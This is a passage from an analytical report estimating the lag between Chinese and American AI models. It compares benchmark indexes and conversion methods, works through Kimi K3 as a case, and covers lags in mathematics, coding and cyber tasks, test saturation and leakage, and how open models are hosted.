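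Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) links the fall to GLM-5.2 and mentions LiveBench, a ranking of language models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, also described as the lowest on record. Later that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 points, or 21% of the leader's score, on version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

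Converting a score gap to months requires a growth rate for the same test, and none of the reports includes one for these percentages. The June scores on the Intelligence Index do allow the conversion.

1. On 7 June, Qwen3.7-Max trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.8 points, or 7.8% of the leader's score.
2. American models had gone from 51 points, with GPT-5.2 in December, to 61.4, with Opus 4.8 in late May. That is nearly two points a month.
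3. Dividing 4.8 points by that rate gives a lag of about two and a half months.

The release dates support this result. GPT-5.4, which scored 56.8, just above Qwen3.7-Max, came out two and a half months before it. On Epoch's scores, which come from different tests, Qwen3.7-Max was about five months behind when it was released.

Changes in the percentage gap are also hard to interpret. A fall from 9% to 6% may mean that Chinese models improved, that the American leader was close to the index's ceiling, or that no new American model had come out that month.

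### Mozilla's four months

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Chinese models were about four months behind, citing Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware, for example, ran the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Version 1.1 of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the source of the figure, gives a lag of about 4.4 months between open and closed models. Mozilla compared models by licence rather than country, so an American open-weight model would count as open and a closed Chinese one, such as Qwen3.7-Max, as closed.

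The 4.4 months don't come from the Intelligence Index, although Mozilla also reports a three-point gap on it. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's figures for the length of software task that models can complete. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months. The lag corresponds to closed models managing tasks 1.74 times as long:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

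The result depends on the doubling time as much as on the measured ratio. The same ratio would give a lag of 3.2 months with the doubling time of about four months that scaling01 uses for the frontier. Mozilla's own fit gives open models a doubling time of 3.9 months. At that pace, they would reach the current level of closed models in about three months, which is a forecast of the forward-looking lag.

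Mozilla compares its figure with Epoch's four-month estimate for open-weight models, and Tom's Hardware describes the two as in line. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's stricter matching rule gives an estimate of six months.

Mozilla's first edition, in July, contained another widely circulated number, a 3% gap. IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026) traces it to votes on Chatbot Arena in March 2026, where closed models led by 3.3%. That lead was 8% in January 2024 and 0.5% in August 2024, and open models drew level in February 2025 after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Like Stanford's 2.7%, the 3% figure measures how people vote and is unrelated to the 4.4 months.

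## Kimi K3 dated by several methods

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Commentators soon estimated that it trailed the American frontier by anywhere from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of that spread came from how they measured the gap, since they were all discussing the same model.

### The claims at release

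The boldest headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article's main evidence came from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Kimi K3 ranked above the two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for building web interfaces, and above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for text in general. The article opened by declaring America's commanding lead gone, but then claimed only that Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models of a few weeks earlier.

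Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the accepted lag of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts say the model could narrow the gap within "weeks". Here "weeks" refers to how soon the gap could shrink, not to its size.

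Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the lag had fallen to "say 3-5 months", from a previous estimate of six to nine months that was debated. He gave no calculation, and offered the range for either the lag between China and the United States or the lag between open and closed models.

Moonshot AI wrote in *Kimi K3* that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than some of the company's admirers made. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

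Other commentators put the lag higher. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, with a minimum of four. The same post quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who found in coding sessions that Kimi K3 was about level with the best public models of early 2026. That implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. The post also reports an estimate of about eight months by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on the quality of the model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Florian Brand complained on Interconnects that after every open release each side picks the benchmarks that suit it, to show that the model is either at the frontier or a year behind.

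### Three ways to turn a score into months

The simplest rule, the bracket, takes the two American record-setters with scores on either side of Kimi K3's and counts the time from each one's release to Kimi K3's. On the ECI, these were GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 161 and 133 days before Kimi K3, so the bracket is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The true lag lies between the two ends, because Kimi K3 is better than the model used for the long end and worse than the one used for the short end. Two of the rules described earlier use the short end. yaroslavvb counts from the first closed model to reach the open model's score, and Epoch does the same but allows a shortfall of one point.

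The width of a bracket depends on how far apart the American releases were, not on how certain the scores are. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released only 12 days apart, so the bracket of 1.2 to 1.6 months looks precise. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a score of 57 and calls it comparable to both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The lag would be 2.8 months if counted from GPT-5.5.

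Interpolation picks a point inside the bracket according to how close Kimi K3's score is to each neighbour:

interpolated lag = long end − (long end − short end) × (*K* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*)

Here *K* is Kimi K3's score, *L* is the score of the American model below it and *H* is the score of the one above. If Kimi K3 scored halfway between the two, the interpolated lag would be the middle of the bracket. The interpolated lag also changes smoothly with the score, whereas a bracket can jump by weeks when a small revision moves a model past one of its neighbours.

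Interpolation assumes that American capability rose evenly between the two releases. It understates the lag if most of the rise came early, because American developers then reached Kimi K3's level sooner than estimated, and overstates the lag if most of the rise came late.

The trend-line lag, which CAISI also reports, is the horizontal distance between the lines fitted to the two countries' record-setting models. When the American line is straight, this amounts to a division:

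trend-line lag = (American line today − Chinese line today) ÷ American rise per month

Kimi K3's own score affects the trend-line lag only by moving the Chinese line up or down a little. The lag describes the usual gap between the two countries, so it overstates how far behind a Chinese model is when that model beats its country's trend and understates it when the model falls short.

### Two indexes compared

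scaling01 applied all three rules to two indexes the day after the announcement. Epoch had not yet published an ECI for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from the benchmark results that Epoch and Moonshot had released. It came to 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

| Rule | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, short end | 1.2 months | 4.4 months | 3.2 months |
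| Interpolated | 1.5 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Bracket, long end | 1.6 months | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Trend-line lag | 2.9 months | 6.1 months | 3.2 months |

Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI adds between three and four months to the estimate under every rule, while changing the rule shifts it by at most 1.7 months on either index. The estimates in the table span 4.9 months, and the choice of index accounts for about two thirds of that range.

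The two indexes also differ for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a month before Kimi K3. yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's September scores give a lag of 6.9 months, measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American record-setter to score above GLM-5.2. Although these lags differ by about three and a half months, the change from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 was similar on both indexes, with the short end falling by 2.2 months on one and 2.5 on the other.

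Several claims made at release match entries in the table. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" fits the five-to-seven-week bracket on the Artificial Analysis index, and thezvi's six months fits the trend-line lag on the ECI. Lambert's three to five months lies between the two and includes the short end of the ECI bracket. None of the figures supports Axios's headline.

### The official score and its interval

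Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives Kimi K3 an ECI of 157.3, which is 1.8 points above the preliminary estimate. The American models' scores had also risen (Fable 5's went from 160 to 162.5, for example), so Kimi K3 was still between GPT-5.3 Codex, now at 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. But it had moved from just above GPT-5.3 Codex to about halfway between the two, which reduced the interpolated lag from 5.3 months to 4.9.

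Looking up the preliminary score of 155.5 in the September table gives a different bracket, 5.3 to 7.1 months, because the score is below GPT-5.3 Codex's in that table.

The published range of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not include the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. Converting points to months at the American pace of 14 points a year gives a rough estimate of its effect. The interpolated lag of 5.3 months becomes 3.0 months at one end of the preliminary interval and 6.7 months at the other. The release dates of American models allow a more careful calculation for the official score.

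| Kimi K3's score | American models on either side | Bracket | Interpolated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154.7 (bottom of the 90% interval) | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.1–7.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 157.3 (central score) | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 159.7 (top of the 90% interval) | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.8–4.4 months | 3.8 months |

The lag could therefore be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9 months. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it because the American frontier rose slowly last winter. OpenAI gained little more than a point in the eight weeks between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, so a slightly lower score for Kimi K3 would add a lot of time to the estimated lag.

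This calculation holds the American scores fixed, though they are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, 153.7 to 159.7, is wider than Kimi K3's. Some of the error is common to all the top models and would cancel, so adding the two intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty. Even so, a lag of a few weeks is outside the range, while Lambert's estimate of three to five months and thezvi's of six are within it.

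The indexes give different estimates partly because they count different American models. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro are enhanced versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If Epoch's frontier left out all the Pro versions, Kimi K3 would fall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the bracket would be 2.8 to 4.4 months. That would halve the difference between the short ends of the ECI and Artificial Analysis brackets.

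All these figures are for release day, when the lag is shortest, so they aren't comparable to Epoch AI's seven-month average, which covers every day since 2023.

### A break in the trend or a point on it

A line fitted to older Chinese models overstates the current lag if Kimi K3 was a sudden jump in capability. If K3 was an ordinary improvement, the excitement in July was mostly about timing.

thezvi took the second view, pointing out that the preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Ethan Mollick, quoted in the same post, thought that Kimi K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve". scaling01 argued that the model's size was unlikely to break the trend. By scaling01's account there had been at most two such breaks in about five years, one when reasoning models appeared in 2024 and a more debatable one when Opus 4.5 made agents much more useful in November 2025. Neither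 had to do with size. thezvi added that Moonshot would need a while before it could get another gain of this kind from a bigger model.

The scores may also overstate Kimi K3's ability. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, accepted that the gap had narrowed but found the model brittle in ways that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. thezvi likewise expected Kimi K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on tests, partly because Moonshot had run all its tests at maximum effort.

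The official score weakens the trend-line argument, which relied on the lower preliminary score. How much depends on where the line starts. The next table shows straight lines fitted to the Chinese record-setters in Epoch's September data, ending with Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, and extended to the day of Kimi K3's release.

| First model on the line | Models | Rise per year | Predicted score on 16 July | 95% range for a new model | Kimi K3's lead over the prediction |
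|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 15 | 13.5 points | 155.2 | 150.8–159.7 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 | 9.5 points | 153.2 | 150.8–155.6 | 4.1 points |

Kimi K3 is somewhat better than the longer line predicts, but well within the normal scatter. It is outside the range for the shorter line, although the lower end of its own interval, 154.7, is inside. The ranges are approximate because they assume that the models scatter independently around the line.

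The shorter line seems more relevant. Epoch starts its current American trend with the first reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first reasoning model to set a Chinese record. It scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which was released less than four weeks earlier. The longer line is fitted across that jump, which makes the scatter look large and makes a new jump look ordinary.

The trend-line lag also depends on which model the Chinese line starts with. Measured against Epoch's own line for the United States, a Chinese line that includes Kimi K3 is 6.6 months behind on 16 July if it starts with DeepSeek-V2 and 7.8 months behind if it starts with DeepSeek-R1. Both lags exceed the 6.1 months that scaling01 found with the July scores. Comparing Kimi K3's own score with the American line gives only 5.1 months, because the model scored above both Chinese lines.

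Much of the recent fall in the interpolated release-day lag had happened by April 2026, three months before Kimi K3. Qwen 3.6 Plus was 8.2 months behind at the end of March, or 4.4 months under Epoch's more lenient one-point rule. The next three Chinese records, from GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, were 5.7 to 6.1 months behind, and Kimi K3 was 4.9 months behind. That was the shortest lag for a Chinese record since July 2025, though DeepSeek-R1 had been only 2.7 months behind in January 2025.

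scaling01 wrote that later Chinese releases would show whether Kimi K3 was a real break or an outlier. In early August, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4, and DeepSeek followed with a new version of V4 Pro at 155.2, six points above the April version. Neither beat Kimi K3, but both were above the shorter line. With three companies ahead of the earlier pace within a month, faster progress across the Chinese field since the spring explains the scores better than a single leap by Moonshot.

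## How the lag differs between mathematics, coding and cyber tasks

Kimi K3 lags by about five months on Epoch's general index, but its results vary widely by task. In July 2026 it led a ranking for building web pages, yet on the hardest tier of FrontierMath it solved fewer than half as many problems as the best American models.

An estimator can measure a separate lag for each kind of task by using only tests of that kind. The lag is then measured against whichever American company is strongest at those tasks. Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for mathematics and for software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's models have done better in software than their general scores suggest. They have done worse in mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came within a point of their general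 scores. Lee found that in September 2026 an OpenAI model led the mathematics version and an Anthropic model led the software one, so Chinese models had a different American rival in each field.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath sorts its problems into four tiers of difficulty. In early 2026 Epoch found Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind the frontier on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. The frontier models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models were versions of Qwen and Kimi. The gap was more obvious on harder problems.

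Kimi K3 did not shorten this lag. The day after Moonshot announced it, scaling01 noted that K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December 2025, so K3 was more than seven months behind in mathematics when it was announced. Moonshot's launch results gave little sign of this weakness because, in scaling01's judgement, none of the 35 benchmarks seriously tested mathematics.

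On Tier 4, the hardest, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The best American score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At that average gain of 6.6 points a month, closing a 50-point gap takes about seven and a half months. This estimate is rough, since Epoch revised the tier in the meantime and scores rarely rise evenly, but it is consistent with the comparison to GPT-5.2 Pro.

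The true lag in mathematics may be somewhat shorter than the measured lag, because OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material that Chinese developers have not. That access alone probably doesn't explain much of the lag, since Anthropic's models also did well.

Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Further improvement in American models may therefore not show in their Tier 4 scores. Estimators can still use the tier to measure the lag until Chinese scores also approach 100%. If a Chinese model scores 60%, for example, they can look up when an American model first did.

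Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark is too hard to provide an estimate of the lag. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. A Chinese model that solved none would tie with those four, and very probably with every older American model, so its score could not be matched to a particular American release date.

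### Coding

Chinese models have their shortest lags on public coding tests, and on some they have none. In Code Arena's front-end ranking, which is based on users' votes, Kimi K3 was rated 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. According to The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. On the usual chess-style scale, a 48-point lead over Fable 5 means winning about 57% of the votes between the two, excluding ties.

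K3 also tied with Fable 5 at the top of KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for AI chips. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3, so the lag on this benchmark was at most about five weeks. Based on such results, scaling01 called K3's coding comparable to the current American frontier but argued that the model as a whole had not caught up.

Private software tests give a longer lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, it did much worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The coding lag for the same model in the same month was therefore zero by the global ranking and more than four months by PortBench.

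Both results may be right, because the tests measure different things. Voters on a front-end ranking judge the page they see, and an attractive page can have unreliable code behind it. PortBench counts how many hidden checks the rewritten program passes. CAISI has not published a PortBench score for Kimi K3, so it is unclear whether K3 would have done better than GLM-5.2. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was just as uneven in October, leading on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but falling far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0.

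### Computer security

The most careful estimate for a single field comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. It used two methods to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed American models.

AISI first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular security skill. It chose them from its full set of 96 because they allowed comparison with older models. It rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Every model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. Running all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens did not change which American models matched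 the Chinese ones.

The other tests were cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack without help. The range AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Chinese model | Test | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
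| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | none; below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The upper end depends on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4 Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the American frontier in security even at release.

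AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks security knowledge. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old models at all four levels of difficulty, but the expert level has only eight tasks, so each one changes the score there by 12.5 percentage points. The claim that the gap narrowed is harder to check than the current lag, since the 2025 figures come from internal tests.

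AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also gave all models the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with V4 Pro, which might partly make up for its lower success rate.

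CAISI used different tests and also estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on cyber tasks, compared with about six months across all subjects. Its scale for cyber tasks alone placed the model level with Opus 4.6. The match is approximate, since GLM-5.2 scored about seven points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, though that difference could be chance. The newest American models were much further ahead.

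| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the benchmark's highest level of success on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. On the 32-step range, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

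The two institutes did not convert these scores into months. K3's place on their cyber scale is also less certain than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench. CAISI's July scores still give a minimum lag. K3 did clearly worse on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before K3, so K3 trailed by more than three months on that test. Small differences in testing between the two reports, whose scores for GLM-5.2 differ by three points, should not change this minimum.

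The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weaker in security than in general tests. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive cyber tasks, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would see few examples of them. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and it would not account for K3's weakness on FrontierMath, because the filters are aimed at security requests.

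Z.ai's next model narrowed the gap again in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, including 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to what CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, also likened its ability to that of Mythos Preview, and report that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model in security. If GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are equally capable, the lag was a little over four months.

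AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of that jump at about the same lag as before. But it still trailed the leaders in October, when the security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

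### How the weights set the overall lag

Suppose a Chinese model is eight months behind in mathematics, one month behind in coding and five months behind in computer security. These lags are invented but roughly match Kimi K3's results if public tests are the measure of coding. The next table averages them using two sets of weights.

| Kind of task | Lag | Equal weights | Weights that favour coding |
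|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 months | 33.3% | 10% |
| Coding | 1 month | 33.3% | 80% |
| Computer security | 5 months | 33.3% | 10% |
| **Overall lag** | | **4.7 months** | **2.1 months** |

Someone who thinks coding matters most can therefore argue that the overall lag is only about two months. Coding arguably does matter most, because companies pay for coding models and because models that write good code can speed up AI research. scaling01 makes the second point about K3, whose skill with code for AI chips lets researchers run experiments faster.

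But if coding has weight *w* and the other two fields share the rest equally, the overall lag is 6.5 − 5.5*w* months, which is two months only when *w* is about 82%. This formula assumes that the coding lag is one month. If private software tests are a better guide and the coding lag is six months, the overall lag is 6.3 months with equal weights and 6.1 months with the weights that favour coding, so the choice of coding test then matters far more than the weight of coding.

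Most indexes average scores and not lags, which gives extra influence to whatever is improving fastest. Suppose American scores rise by four points a month in coding and by two points a month in each of the other fields. With the same invented lags, the score gaps are 16 points in mathematics (two times eight), 4 in coding and 10 in computer security. They add up to 30 points. American scores in the three fields together rise by eight points a month, so the lag on an equally weighted index is 30 ÷ 8, or 3.75 months. The plain average of the lags was 4.7. In symbols:

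overall lag = Σ(*w* × *r* × *L*) ÷ Σ(*w* × *r*)

Here *w* is a field's weight, *r* is the American rise in points per month and *L* is the lag in that field. The formula assumes that progress is steady and that the same models set the American frontier in every field.

### Saturated and leaked tests

Saturation can erase the measured lag, as CAISI's mathematics results show. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8, an American model released 19 days earlier, on two of CAISI's three mathematics contests. It even beat Mythos Preview on one of them.

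| Contest | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 98.7% |

In June 2026, Chinese models had almost caught up on these mathematics contests, but a month later a stronger Chinese model trailed by more than seven months on FrontierMath. The contests could not show such a gap because every model solved nearly all the problems. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 there is little more than one problem.

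A saturated test pulls the estimated lag towards zero because the Chinese model ties with the newest American one, however long ago American models first reached the ceiling. If three mathematics tests each give a lag of eight months and one then saturates, the average falls to 5.3 months even though the other two are unchanged. The effect is strongest under rules like Epoch's, which start counting only when the best American score rises clearly above the Chinese score, because that never happens on a saturated test. Counting from the first American model to reach the same score avoids this in principle, but near the ceiling one lucky answer can change which model counts as first.

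Leaked questions also shorten the measured lag. Suppose a Chinese model can solve 40% of a test's problems without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions and answers were in its training data. If it gets all of those right and 40% of the others, it scores 52%. If American scores rise by four points a month, the extra 12 points shorten the measured lag by three months.

This can happen even if the leak doesn't favour Chinese developers. A backward-looking lag compares a new Chinese model with older American ones, which may have finished training before the questions leaked. Even if every new model in both countries was trained on the same leaked questions, the Chinese model's score rises relative to those of the older American models.

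*How far behind are open models* has the best evidence on the size of the effect. It covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months from when the first closed model crosses each one to when the first open model does. Across about 110 such crossings, the recent lag is eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Restricting the open models to Chinese ones makes little difference after July 2024. The post attributes the difference between private and public benchmarks to open-weight developers leaving some test questions in their training data, training for the tests, or both.

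The same data make it hard to tell how much the lag really differs between kinds of task. The three reasoning tests showed a longer lag than the other categories, but all were private, and according to the post there is too little data to separate the effect of task type from the effect of privacy. Mathematics and coding are hard to compare for the same reason, since FrontierMath is private and K3's best coding results came from public tests. In computer security, however, K3 scored less than half the American average on ExploitBench, which is public, so leaked questions cannot explain the whole pattern.

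Private tests are biased in the other direction. According to the post, companies with closed models have had some exposure to FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles. If that raised their scores, American models crossed the thresholds too early, and the estimated lag of eight to ten months is too long.

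## Testing open Chinese models against closed American ones

The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is between open and closed models from any country. It is hard to separate from the lag between Chinese and American models, because nearly every leading Chinese model is open-weight and the leading American models are closed. Testers also have to run open and closed models differently, which may account for some of the measured lag.

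### Nationality and openness

Four models from the summer and early autumn of 2025 include one for each combination of country (American or Chinese) and access (open or closed). Epoch AI gave them these scores in its original table.

| Model | Country | Access | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | Closed | 7 August | 150.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Open | 5 August | 139.64 |
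| Qwen3-Max | China | Closed | 24 September | 145.28 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | China | Open | 25 July | 145.26 |

OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored ten points less than the closed model OpenAI released two days later. Alibaba's open Qwen3 and closed Qwen3-Max scored the same, although the interval for Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide. By Epoch's one-point rule, gpt-oss-120b trailed the American frontier by 7.6 months on the day it came out, while the open Qwen3 trailed the frontier by 3.6 months. The lag between open and closed American models would therefore have been about twice as long as the Chinese lag that day.

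*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that China's best open models overtook America's on both Arena and the Artificial Analysis index in late 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026. The lead reflects what American companies choose to release more than what they can build. Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), ranked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b below two Chinese open models but noted that it was much smaller than either.

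Closed Chinese models make little difference to China's lag. Leaving out Qwen3-Max does not change the lag at the end of 2025, because the open Qwen3 scored only 0.02 points lower. In late May 2026, the closed Qwen3.7-Max led the best open Chinese model by 2.6 points on Epoch's September scores. Leaving out that model makes the lag 23 days longer.

In CAISI's December 2025 table, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an open American model released 16 days earlier, on six of eight benchmarks. It scored lower on the two security tests, CVE-Bench (37% against 42%) and Cybench (40% against 49.5%). Since gpt-oss is also open, DeepSeek's weakness in security at that time can't have come only from comparing open models with closed ones.

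No American company has released an open model at the frontier, so testers can't run a leading American model under the same conditions as a Chinese one and see whether its score drops. Nationality and openness have also become more closely linked. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Z.ai and Moonshot used to release both open and closed models, then moved towards openness.

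### Where an open model runs

A tester can run an open model on private servers, use its developer's service or pay another company that hosts it. Kimi K3 is available from 11 providers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers of the same model differ in speed and in how much text they let it process at once.

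The developer's own service is the natural reference for a model's performance, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that it often gives weaker guarantees of data security, so evaluators may not want to send it private questions. Neither CAISI nor AISI used the Chinese developers' services for the open models in its published lag estimates. Avoiding those services protects the questions, but testers must then install the models correctly themselves or rely on another host.

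Epoch considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Some providers returned empty answers, and some cut answers off before the limit they advertised. One intermediary failed to pass the reasoning setting on to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three settings. Epoch normally clears such errors before publishing scores, but in this experiment it counted them as wrong answers, which made the differences between providers larger.

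Providers also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3. Estimates made soon after a release are therefore the most likely to be affected by faulty hosting, which makes the Chinese model look worse and the lag look longer.

Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond on Bedrock than with the leading provider, and 10% lower on AIME 2025. Its results on Bedrock have since improved. The model is American, so differences between providers are a problem for open-weight models from any country.

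Agents are even more vulnerable because they work through tool calls, the structured text a model writes to run a program or a search. Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to each provider in November 2025 for its *K2 Vendor Verifier* and checked the format of the tool calls that came back. The share of valid calls ranged from 83% to 100% for Kimi K2 Thinking and from 72% to 100% for the earlier Kimi K2 0905.

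Testers who run the model themselves can also get faulty tool calls. In a test by Moonshot, which makes K2 Thinking, only 87% of the model's tool calls were valid when it ran on vLLM, free software for running open models. At that rate, an agent has about a 25% chance of making ten calls without an error, although it may be able to correct a failed call. Moonshot competes with other hosts and has an interest in showing their faults, but it published the code and half of the test requests, so others can check its results.

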